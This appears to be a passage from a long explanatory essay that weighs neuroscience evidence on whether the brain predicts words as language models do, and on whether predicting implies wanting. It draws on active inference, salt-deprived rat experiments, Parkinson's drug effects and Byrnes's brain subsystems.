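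Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They repeated the analysis with arbitrary vectors after removing pairs of words that occurred more than once, and the vectors still predicted brain activity before a word's onset. But when Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated pairs, arbitrary vectors also still predicted the sound before onset. Dependencies between words extend beyond particular pairs. For example, a noun might follow "the", "a" and "my" once each. No pair repeats, but the sound before the noun is always that of a short, unstressed word.

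A more thorough correction is to residualise the vectors. For each word, the researchers use a regression to predict its vector from the preceding word's vector, then subtract the prediction. For "Holmes", this leaves the part that "Sherlock" could not linearly predict. After this correction, a word's vector no longer predicted the vectors of earlier words. The correction failed for sound, because the residualised vectors still predicted the acoustics before word onset, and in natural speech they still did so better for predictable words.

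The correction fails because it changes only the word vectors, which are one side of the regression. A residualised vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, and the audio just before it still contains the sound of "Sherlock", so the regression can relearn the link between them. Brain recordings have the same problem, because adjusting the vectors doesn't remove the brain's response to "Sherlock" from the data.

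Schönmann and colleagues found the same pattern in the podcast from the original study, where the sound before onset was even easier to predict than the brain activity had been. The test with wrong guesses seems open to a similar objection. GPT-2 predicted "ocean" because of the words "deep in the", so the vector for "ocean" carries information about those words and could help predict the brain's response to them.

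Schönmann and colleagues propose that brain activity before a word begins should count as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about that word than a passive baseline such as the sound. Their own recordings do not meet this standard, but a brain that did predict could easily fall short too, because brain recordings are noisy and audio is not. They therefore say that their results do not show that the brain makes no predictions. Their work does, however, undermine the use of this early activity as evidence of prediction, which was the most direct evidence for the claim.

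### Responses to surprising words

An older kind of evidence comes from responses after a word arrives. If listeners predict words, unexpected ones should cause a larger response or take longer to process. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* describes surprisal as a robust predictor of both reading times and brain activity. In an MEG study, *Lexical Frequency and Sentence Context Influence the Brain's Response to Single Words*, surprisal explained brain activity that word frequency and length could not, with a peak 400 milliseconds after the word began. Goldstein and colleagues found a peak at about the same time in their podcast listeners.

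Schönmann and colleagues cite many such studies, including one from 2022 led by Micha Heilbron, who also co-wrote the reanalysis. Together they link brain responses to predictability at several levels, from speech sounds to words and meanings. This evidence is much harder to dismiss than the evidence from activity before word onset, because many laboratories have found it using several methods, and because surprisal studies usually control for other word properties.

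However, a response after the word arrives is only indirect evidence of a prediction made before it. An unexpected word may also be harder to combine with the rest of the sentence, even if the listener had predicted nothing. Researchers in the field first used surprisal to measure how hard a word is to integrate into the grammar of a sentence. In the MEG study just mentioned, surprisal also predicted brain activity when the words of each sentence were in scrambled order. Participants could have anticipated little in those sentences, so some of the effect probably has a source other than prediction.

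Controlled experiments can test for predictions before a word appears without relying on natural speech. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun referred to something animate. The sentences paused for a second before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they wouldn't in ordinary conversation.

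### Forecasts eight words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for predictions over a longer range. They built an encoding model of fMRI recordings from 304 people listening to stories, using GPT-2's activity for the current word. They then added GPT-2's activity for seven consecutive later words and measured how much the fit improved. The improvement was greatest, averaging 23%, when the last of the seven was eight words ahead, or about three seconds of speech. Frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than temporal ones.

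Caucheteux and colleagues argue that the brain predicts several levels of representation over several timescales, whereas GPT-2 is trained to predict only the next word. When they trained GPT-2 further to predict its own internal representation of the word eight places ahead, as well as the next word, its fit to activity in frontal and parietal areas rose by a little over 2%. This evidence for richer prediction in the brain is also evidence that the brain and GPT-2 do not have identical objectives.

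But here too, later words carry information about earlier ones, and fMRI has trouble separating the two. The scanner took a reading every 1.5 seconds, and the researchers summed the model's activity for all the words spoken in each interval.

Azizpour and colleagues repeated the test on recordings with finer time resolution, using the Sherlock Holmes MEG data and the podcast data from the 2022 study. Adding the next word's vector to the current word's did not improve the fit until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. New words arrived every 230 to 240 milliseconds on average, so the improvement began only once the next word was audible. Adding the previous word's vector improved the fit immediately.

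This result fits the dependency explanation. If the vector for "Holmes" predicts earlier activity only because it carries information about "Sherlock", it should add nothing once the model includes the vector for "Sherlock". In a similar test, Goldstein and colleagues had found that the upcoming word did add information before its onset. But they used arbitrary vectors of 50 numbers, and a linear regression on 50 numbers cannot fit a separate response to each of the podcast's many different words. The upcoming word may therefore have supplied information about the preceding word that the model lacked.

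Azizpour and colleagues also asked whether activity before a word resembles activity after it. They fitted an encoding model to activity about 300 milliseconds after onset, when the brain's response to the word peaks, and tested it on activity from before onset. The model worked on at most the last 400 milliseconds before the word. This overlap disappeared when they removed the correlation between earlier and later brain activity, although vectors could still predict activity before onset. They conclude that the activity before onset is not an early version of the brain's response to the word.

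The paper is still an unrevised preprint, and the journal eLife rates its evidence as "incomplete". One reviewer objected that a prediction need not look like the response to the word itself. The brain might represent what it expects in a more abstract form, or as probabilities over many words, and convert this when the word arrives. Azizpour and colleagues accept this objection to their comparison of activity before and after onset, but answer that adding the next word's vector should have helped if the brain represented that word in any form that a linear model can read. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a negative result, and another reviewer noted that the paper largely lacks significance tests. Azizpour and colleagues also gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context and left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which may have removed some of the rarer and more meaningful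 words. They have promised to address all three problems.

People probably predict some of what they are about to hear. The main evidence for this comes from the surprisal studies and controlled experiments. It is much less certain that people continuously predict the specific next word, as a language model does.

### Predicting words and learning by predicting them

Evidence that the brain predicts words continuously would only establish what it does while listening. Antonello points out in *Language Models* (2026), his commentary on the reanalysis, that predictive coding is also a theory of learning. The recordings in this section come from people who already knew the language. The encoding analyses relate their brain activity to words, but do not measure whether a failed prediction changed how they processed language afterwards.

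GPT-2 shows that a system can predict words without learning from its errors. During training, its prediction errors changed its parameters. When the researchers later ran it on the podcast transcript, it assigned probabilities to every word and was often wrong, but its parameters stayed fixed. A system can also become able to predict by learning in some other way. A child who learned to talk by trying to make herself understood would come to know which words tend to follow which, and could use that knowledge to anticipate what people were about to say.

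To show that prediction is a learning objective of the brain, an experiment would have to change people's prediction errors and find that their learning changed as a result. Antonello similarly argues that encoding results across the field are correlations and need causal experiments to supplement them.

Prediction could also be one of several learning objectives in the brain. A base model is trained only on next-word loss, but a child who asks for a drink finds out both whether her sentence was well formed and whether it got her the drink. She might learn the language from prediction errors and learn what is worth asking for from rewards. According to active inference, the brain doesn't need a separate reward signal.

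## Active inference, where wanting is a kind of prediction

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist at University College London who developed active inference, proposes that an organism acts to make its own predictions come true. Most theories of motivation assume that a brain needs something besides accurate expectations to make one outcome worth pursuing over another, but active inference does not. If Friston is right, wanting is a kind of predicting, and a system that learns to predict might learn to want in the process.

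### Acting to make a prediction true

A mismatch between a prediction and the senses can be reduced by changing the prediction or by acting to change what is sensed. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026) give an example from speech in *Active inference and speech motor control*. A listener who expects "head" but hears "had" can conclude that the speaker said "had", or adjust her expectation of how that vowel sounds. A speaker who intends "head" but hears herself say "had" changes the position of her vocal tract until the sound matches her prediction.

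The theory applies the same idea to muscles. In active inference, the brain sends a prediction of how the muscles and joints will feel during a movement, instead of the motor commands it sends in conventional models. The prediction is false at first, because the arm has not moved, and reflexes contract the muscles until it becomes true. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) describe a simulated agent that produces something like handwriting in this way. It expects a series of locations to attract its finger, predicts the sensations that would follow, and exerts forces on its joints that produce those sensations.

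Whether the brain revises a prediction or acts on it depends on precision, the confidence it assigns to the prediction relative to sensory evidence. The brain revises a low-precision prediction to fit the evidence, but it keeps a prediction with very high precision and moves the body to fulfil it. A desire is then a prediction held firmly enough for the brain to act on it. As Yon and colleagues describe the view, a hungry rat predicts that its hunger will end, so it also predicts that it will press the lever that delivers food, and this prediction leads it to press the lever. They quote a 2020 paper that Friston co-wrote, according to which "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

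Active inference needs a new definition of reward, and Friston and Parr suggest that a reward is whatever outcome an organism would reach by behaving in the way that is most plausible for it. They also think dopamine signals confidence in a plan, whereas many neuroscientists think it signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Part of their evidence is that dopamine medication improves slowed movement in people with Parkinson's disease before they could have learned anything from new rewards. This is a good argument against dopamine being only a teaching signal, but it doesn't rule out a separate signal that motivates action directly.

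### Choosing between plans

Reflexes can move an arm to a predicted position, but an animal looking for food has to compare courses of action whose results lie in the future. Friston and Parr therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, in which reflexes fulfil predictions, from planning, in which the agent's model includes the consequences of what it might do. A planning agent chooses the policy, or course of action, with the lowest expected free energy:

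G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p(o|C)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is a policy, o is an outcome that the agent could observe, and s is a state of the world that it cannot observe directly.
- q(o|π) is the probability the agent gives to each outcome if it follows the policy. This is an ordinary forecast.
- C stands for the agent's prior preferences, and p(o|C) is the probability that these preferences assign to each outcome. An outcome the agent wants has a high probability here, however unlikely it is in fact.
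- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each outcome, one multiplies the forecast probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the preferred probability, then adds up the results.
- p(o|s) is the probability of each outcome in a given state, H is the entropy (uncertainty) of those probabilities, and E is the average over the states that the agent expects the policy to lead to.

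The KL term, called risk, is zero when the forecast matches the preferences exactly. The other term, ambiguity, is high when outcomes reveal little about the state of the world. An agent that reduces ambiguity seeks out informative situations, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives the example of switching on a light in the dark.

To see where the goals are in this formula, suppose that each state produces exactly one outcome, so that ambiguity is zero. An agent can follow policy A, which yields food with probability 0.9 and warmth with probability 0.1, or policy B, which reverses these numbers. If its prior preferences are 0.8 for food and 0.2 for warmth, the risk of policy A is

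0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

A second agent has the opposite preferences, 0.2 for food and 0.8 for warmth. For this agent, the risk of policy A is 1.146 nats.

| Policy | Risk if the agent prefers food (0.8, 0.2) | Risk if the agent prefers warmth (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: food 0.9, warmth 0.1 | 0.037 | 1.146 |
| B: food 0.1, warmth 0.9 | 1.146 | 0.037 |
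| Certain food | 0.223 | 1.609 |

Both agents make the same forecasts and minimise the same quantity. They differ only in C, their prior preferences over outcomes, so one chooses option A and the other chooses option B. A shared objective therefore does not imply shared goals, even in the theory that ties wanting most closely to prediction.

In the last row of the table, the agent that prefers food gives a certain meal a worse score than a 90% chance of one, because its preferences describe a mixture of outcomes and a certain meal departs further from that mixture. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, show how this differs from ordinary decision theory. If the logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability is its utility, an agent that only maximised expected utility would take the certain meal. Expected free energy also gives credit for information.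 When ambiguity is zero, the agent learns about the world only from a policy with uncertain results, so a certain meal gets no such credit.

Sweeney and colleagues also describe how scores become choices. The probability of an action is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp[−γG(a)]

where π₀(a) is the strength of the agent's habit of taking action a, and γ sets how strongly G affects the choice. If the habits favour neither policy and γ is 1, the agent that prefers food chooses policy A about 75% of the time. With γ at 4, it does so about 99% of the time.

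### The dark room

If organisms act to avoid surprise, it is puzzling that they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston replies that surprise depends on what an organism's model predicts. A dark room's own entropy, H(s), is low because the sensations s hardly vary. But an organism minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. Suppose an animal adapted to caves gives darkness a probability of 0.99 at each moment, while a person gives it 0.01. Darkness then produces 0.01 nats of surprise per moment for the cave animal and 4.6 for the person. The person expects light, food and company, so the room surprises her and she leaves. *Exploration, novelty,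 surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that such expectations can be innate, like an aversion to dehydration, or come from experience.

This answers the puzzle as stated, but Thornton objects that the theory now permits almost anything. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of each robot's image. One robot expects solid objects under natural light and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third expects fine texture, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world roughly as people do, so it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

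Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy (an upper limit on surprise) in its environment. Clark doubts that the free energy principle could identify one kind of agent as optimal, since many animals share a woodland and each is adapted to it in its own way. He also expects much of the human mind to reflect accidents of evolution and culture that the principle does not predict.

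Thornton's robots are a useful test of whether a shared objective implies shared goals, because they have one objective and receive the same image but do four different things. Friston's reply explains the differences by what each robot expects, which means we can't infer a system's goals from its objective alone. The inference is even weaker because the theory is so general. Friston and Parr say that anything with characteristic states can be described as if it were engaged in predictive coding, and Yon and colleagues give the range as "brain, bacterium or birch tree". We therefore learn very little about what a person wants from the fact that their brain has this objective.

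### One state or two

Treating an organism's goals as expectations raises a further difficulty, because expectations are supposed to respond to evidence. The philosopher Colin Klein asks why a creature that only wants to reduce prediction error would bother to act. A starving man could look for food, but he could also stop predicting that he eats when he is hungry. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) call this the Humean challenge, after David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. Predictive processing is the wider family of theories that explain the mind as working to reduce prediction error.

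Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, concludes that solutions within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He thinks the free-energy principle, Friston's claim that all living systems minimise free energy, might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. He also reports an objection from Wolfgang Schwartz. Many versions of the theory hold that what a person perceives is the brain's best current prediction. If a person reaches for a mug by predicting that she is holding it, she should hallucinate holding it, which is absurd.

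Yon and colleagues make a related objection about precision. A person who wants a mug needs to represent both where her hand is and where she would like it to be, which a single prediction cannot do. To keep the prediction "my hand is on the mug" from being corrected, the brain has to give less weight to evidence that the hand is somewhere else. But people adjust a reach mid-movement if something disturbs it, which they could hardly do if they were ignoring where their hand was. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not separate beliefs from desires, but they deny that this could be true of every level. They also point to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who can feel a strong urge to do something that they believe will have no effect.

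According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Clark replies that some predictions are much harder to revise than others. Predictions that keep an organism alive are deeply ingrained, so the brain treats them as highly precise. Other predictions gain or lose precision as circumstances change, which explains why food motivates a hungry person but not a full one. Clark adds that his theory is no worse at explaining these shifts than rival theories that represent probability and value separately.

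Kiverstein and colleagues develop this reply using "first priors", a term they take from Allen and Tsakiris. First priors are predictions about the bodily conditions a person must maintain to stay alive, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C. A starving man cannot simply revise such a prediction, because his brain gives any departure from it high precision and prioritizes actions that correct it. Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to habits and skills, so the expectation of morning coffee can be a first prior too. This lets them explain wants that have little to do with survival, including dangerous hobbies.

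Kiverstein and colleagues also think that precision is not enough to explain desire. Suppose one person wants ice cream strongly, another weakly and a third not at all. They ask why a large prediction error should move anyone, even if the strongest desire has the largest error. They answer that the outcome has to matter to the person, and that feelings register how much it matters. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that wanting is a kind of prediction. They explain feelings as responses to departures from first priors. If feelings are only further prediction errors, we still don't know why errors motivate, and if feelings are more than that, prediction alone does not explain desire.

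A better reply may be that the theory has two versions. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* distinguishes "optimistic" predictive processing, in which an agent acts because it predicts that things will go well, from "preference" predictive processing, in which it compares policies by their expected free energy. The objections from Klein and from Yon and colleagues apply mainly to the optimistic version. The formula for expected free energy uses separate distributions for what the agent forecasts, q(o|π), and what it prefers, p(o|C), so an agent can forecast only a 10% chance of food and still have a preference of 0.8 for it without deceiving itself.

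This version gains plausibility by giving up the claim that desires are nothing but predictions. Sweeney and colleagues describe C as a fixed preference that encodes the agent's goals and comes from outside the calculation. C is a probability distribution, but the agent does not lower the probability it assigns to food when food fails to appear. By the rough test of direction of fit, C is a desire. Yon and colleagues had suggested that models of this kind could restore the distinction between belief and desire, which they said they would welcome.

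### Looking for C in a language model

The comparison with next-word prediction is closer than it first appears, because the two objectives contain the same expression. Risk can be split into a cross-entropy and an entropy:

risk = −Σ q(o|π) ln p(o|C) − H[q(o|π)]

For policy A and the agent that prefers food, the cross-entropy is 0.362 nats and the forecast's entropy is 0.325 nats, so the divergence is 0.037 nats. A language model's average loss is also a cross-entropy, with word frequencies in place of the forecast and the model's probabilities in place of the preferences.

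Next-word training and active inference change different parts of the formula. In next-word training, the text fixes the frequencies, and gradient descent changes the probabilities inside the logarithm. An active inference agent instead has fixed preferences inside the logarithm and changes the frequencies by acting on the world. A language model and an active inference agent could therefore have the same formula in their objectives even though the model learns to describe the world and the agent tries to alter it.

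Next-word training has no equivalent of C, because the loss does not rank outcomes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a similar case in people. In a common laboratory task, participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and it can make sense to model them as reducing their uncertainty about the direction without preferring one direction over another.

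Training on a fixed text also gives a model no way to change its input. The next word is already set whatever the model predicts, so trying to make the text more predictable could not lower the loss. This would be different if the model's predictions influenced the events it had to predict.

A base model generating text affects its own input, because each word it writes becomes part of what it reads next. This looks a little like Friston and Parr's mere active inference, with the program that picks words in place of the reflexes. A defender of active inference could also say that the model's C is the distribution of text it has learned. Sampling words in proportion to the model's probabilities produces text that matches that distribution, so the risk would be zero and the model would look like a perfectly successful agent.

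But this description fits anything that produces outcomes at random. A loaded die that lands on six half the time also has zero risk if its "preference" is to land on six half the time. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no preferences about a variable the same way, as "liking whatever we predict will happen". A substantive claim about a model's goals requires a C that can be identified separately from the model's predictions.

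An experimenter could test whether a language model has ordinary text as a goal or only predicts it by changing what the model writes. Suppose a base model has written "The nurse gave him a glass of" and is about to add "water", but the experimenter inserts "gravel" instead. A person who said the wrong word would usually correct it, and a model with ordinary text as a goal should also try to steer back towards ordinary text. A model that only predicts would treat "gravel" as evidence about what kind of text this is and might continue with a surreal story. The experimenter would need to choose passages carefully, because people do correct themselves in writing and a good predictor will sometimes imitate them.

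Another test is whether the model makes its input easier to predict. For the earlier predictor trained on corpus A, writing "help" 90% of the time gives an average surprise of 0.325 nats, while always writing "help" would reduce it to 0.105. An agent that wanted to avoid surprise would choose "help" every time, and over a longer text it might settle on repeating one phrase, the written equivalent of a dark room. Ordinary sampling doesn't do this. If a model has learned its training text well, the text it generates is, on average, about as surprising as the text it learned from. Engineers can set the program to pick the likeliest word each time, but their choice doesn't show that the model has a preference.

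A base model corresponds better to the habits, π₀, in Sweeney and colleagues' formula for choosing actions than to the preferences, C. It has learned what people tend to write next, whether or not the result is good for anyone. Post-training that rewards highly rated responses comes closer to supplying preferences, because the ratings rank outcomes. A prompt can also assign a goal, as it did for the agent in the grid maze. Animals have preferences without post-training or prompts, in part because their bodies can run short of what they need.

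## Salt-deprived rats and the brain's sources of wanting

A healthy rat finds very salty water disgusting, but a rat short of sodium drinks it eagerly. An experimenter can therefore change what a rat wants without teaching it anything new. Robinson and Berridge (2013) used this fact in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* to test whether an animal's wants follow from what it has learned to predict.

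### The lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge gave twelve female rats a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't usually drink salt water that strong by choice, so a tube squirted it into their mouths. Each time, a metal lever first slid out of the chamber wall and a distinctive sound played. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, signaled a sugar solution delivered the same way. Nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers didn't affect what the rats received.

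After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency and produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. In the crucial test, the levers appeared without any solution, so the rats could not discover that strong salt now tasted good.

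| Lever | What followed it in training | Response in the normal state | Response when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 9% salt solution | Avoidance | Approach, sniffing and nibbling |
| Sugar | 17% sugar solution | Approach and nibbling | No significant change |
| Control | Nothing | Almost no approach | No significant change |

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats still ignored the control lever, so a general interest in levers cannot explain the change. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

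Later that day, they gave the rats the salt solution again. Licking movements that signal pleasure were about 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. With free access to a weaker salt solution overnight, the rats drank 20.7 ml, compared with 2.7 ml normally.

Once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first test, because by then the rats had tasted strong salt both with and without a sodium deficit and could have learned from the difference. Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change on the first test appeared in essentially all of them.

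### What the rats had stored

Nothing that happened between training and the test gave the rats a reason to stop expecting salt after the lever. Their prediction stayed the same, but they now wanted the salt.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), Dayan and Berridge consider what kind of learning makes this possible. The rats changed their behavior at once, so they must have stored what followed the lever, a strong taste of salt, and worked out its value from their current bodily state. If they had stored only a value for the lever, such as "bad", they would have kept avoiding it until new experience corrected that value.

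Robinson and Berridge use an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified notation, it is

value of cue = r + ln κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned in training, κ is the effect of the animal's current state, V(next) is the value of what comes later, and γ discounts that later value for the delay. In the training state κ is 1, so ln κ is zero. In an invented example, r is −2 for the salt lever and nothing else of value follows. If sodium depletion raises κ to 55, ln κ rises to about 4, and the lever's value becomes about +2.

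But if the same κ applied to every cue, the control lever would go from 0 to 4 and become attractive as well. The bodily state has to act on salt in particular, which is why Dayan and Berridge think the rats stored the identity of the taste.

The rats may have come to expect the taste to be pleasant. More than 80% of them made the licking movements of pleasure towards the end of the lever's appearance, before tasting any salt in the new state. Their prediction of which taste would come stayed the same, and it is this prediction that resembles a language model's prediction of which word will come.

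### Berridge's "wanting"

Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to mark it as a technical term for incentive salience, the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on an animal's attention and movements. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, someone can "want" a thing in this sense without a conscious goal. "Wanting" is also separate from "liking", which is the pleasure of getting the thing.

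The idea that bodily states change how strongly cues motivate an animal predates the experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a food cue motivates a hungry animal much more than a full one.

A rat can "want" something without having a goal, as when it nibbles a dry metal lever that brings it no salt. Better evidence for a goal comes from other studies that Dayan and Berridge cite, in which rats with a new salt appetite returned to places where they had found salt, worked for it, or drank liquids that had once contained it. These are different ways to reach the same outcome, although some could also reflect attraction to cues.

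### Activity in the reward system

To see which brain areas took part, Robinson and Berridge gave each of 21 other rats one of four treatments and measured Fos, a protein neurons make after being active. The largest increase came when sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos was about 1,700% above the level in normal rats. It rose by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. According to Dayan and Berridge, salt appetite without the lever produced no significant rise there.

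The paper's summary also lists the orbitofrontal cortex, but the increase in that area was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With so few rats per treatment, the exact percentages mean little. Fos also cannot show whether the activity made the rats approach the lever or resulted from their excitement after they approached it. An earlier experiment by Berridge's group helps with this problem because it used a sound with no location that a rat could approach. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, another part of the reward system, still fired more, but only when the salt cue and salt appetite occurred together.

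Recordings of dopamine neurons match the behaviour. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty solution pushed dopamine neuron activity below baseline when rats were in their normal state. After sodium depletion, the same kind of solution produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

### Salt appetite as a violated prediction

A supporter of active inference could describe all this without a separate source of wanting. On that reading, the body predicts that its sodium will stay within a certain range. When depletion violates the prediction, the rat acts to make it true again. The sodium range is one of the animal's prior preferences, like core temperature in Kiverstein and colleagues' account.

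*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* presents a related model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The model includes a drive that grows as the body moves away from its set point. In a simple version, the drive is the squared distance from the set point, and the reward is the amount the drive falls. Suppose the set point is 100 units of sodium and a squirt of salt adds 10. For a rat already at 100, the drive rises from 0 to 100, so the reward is −100. For a rat at 70, the drive falls from 900 to 400, so the reward is 500. The rewards differ even though both rats can predict the same squirt.

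A rat would approach the lever under either reading, so the salt experiment does not distinguish between them. The rat's attraction to the lever itself fits Berridge's account more naturally, because gnawing metal would not help a rat correct its sodium level. But active inference could explain the gnawing as a habit that usually leads animals to food.

If Berridge is right, the brain has machinery that turns predictions into wants, and a system could learn to predict without it. The third step of the argument, from a shared objective to shared goals, then fails because the objective leaves out what determines the goals. If active inference is right, wanting and predicting share an objective, but that objective does not determine what the animal wants, just as it did not for the agents that preferred food or warmth. What the rat wants depends on the sodium range its body predicts. Evolution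 set that range, and the rat does not revise it when its sodium runs low.

### Parkinson's drugs and compulsive gambling

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients then begin to gamble or shop compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) reports on 3,090 patients, of whom 5.0% had a gambling problem and 5.7% bought things compulsively. Including compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating, 17.1% of the patients on an agonist had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9% of the others.

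The survey examined each patient only once, so patients on agonists may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as age. Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008), in *Long-term follow-up of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 15 patients who had developed an impulse control disorder after starting an agonist. Twelve had since stopped the drug or cut the dose considerably, and ten of those no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The study had no comparison group, but the improvement makes it more likely that the drug was responsible.

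A drug that acts on dopamine changed what these patients wanted, without any obvious change in their knowledge of language or of the world. Their case is less clear-cut than the rats' because dopamine also affects learning. If an agonist weakens learning from losses, patients may come to expect too much from gambling, in which case their predictions would have changed along with their wants.

### Severe aphasia

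The opposite test is whether people can still reason after damage to the language network. The evidence that they can, which Xie and Alanwar also cite, comes from careful but very small studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

Varley and Siegal (2000) tested one man who had severe difficulty with grammar. He could still work out the causes of events and what another person would believe. Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere. The men struggled with sentences in which word order decides who did what to whom, yet they could distinguish 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets. Klessinger and colleagues (2007) found that one man could still do algebra.

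None of these studies measured what the patients wanted. Their willingness to do a set of sums for a researcher suggests some purpose, but only indirectly. A direct test would be a wordless version of the one with the mice and the flavoured drink. The results do show that an adult can keep reasoning in several ways after severe damage to the brain areas that language models fit best. But the patients had used language for decades before their injuries, so reasoning and purposes may still need language to develop.

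### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes dividing the brain into two subsystems, which would explain these cases. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem form the steering subsystem, which has specific, genetically encoded reactions, such as making food more rewarding when the body is undernourished.

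The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a person's brainstem rewards high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so similar learning systems learn to do very different things.

Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) applies this to the rats. A rat's learning subsystem sends the same signal that salt is about to arrive whether or not the rat is short of sodium. An innate circuit in the steering subsystem makes that signal aversive when the rat has enough sodium and attractive when it is short. Byrnes also considers whether the rats could have learned that salt is good when they need it, since they may have been slightly short of salt before and their ordinary food was probably a little salty. He thinks this less likely but worth checking.

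Byrnes contrasts the salt study with one by Dickinson and Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty rather than hungry, they didn't favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. So rats do not always adjust their actions to a new bodily need. He suspects that timing explains much of the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the eight-second signal ended, whereas a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk over and collect its drink. On his account, the signals that carry information about a specific taste to the steering subsystem fade quickly with delay.

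Byrnes's division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, which stacked a reptilian brain, a limbic system and a neocortex in the order they supposedly evolved. He agrees that the theory is wrong but says his version doesn't need its evolutionary story, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open where the boundary between the subsystems lies. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the cortex and nearby structures are organised instead of from the brainstem. He replied that when a connection between the two does something important, it is somewhat arbitrary which side gets the credit.

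The Fos results are also inconclusive. The largest increase was in the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem could have caused that activity, so the finding is compatible with his account, but the experiment did not test where the change began.

Byrnes's claim that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem is also easy to overstate. He says that an explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, comes from innate drives combined with learned concepts. A drive for status might lead one person to chess and another to politics. Knowing someone's innate drives would therefore not be enough to know their goals, but it is hard to see why a person without any drives would prefer one learned possibility to another.

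### What a base model lacks

The language network lies in the cortex, so it belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem. None of the comparisons described earlier tried to fit a language model to the hypothalamus or brainstem. Even if the language network did learn by next-word prediction, on Byrnes's view it would not supply motivation by itself. Jeff Hawkins, whose writing influenced Byrnes, says the cortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values".

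Byrnes distinguishes between learning from prediction errors, which changes a system's parameters, and being motivated to reduce them, which affects its decisions. He considers the first uncontroversial in the cortex and is unsure whether people have the second. Next-word training is an example of the first, so the next-word loss can direct a base model's learning without giving the model a steering subsystem. The brain may also have no single objective for a model to share. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution built highly specific cost functions for different parts of the cortex.

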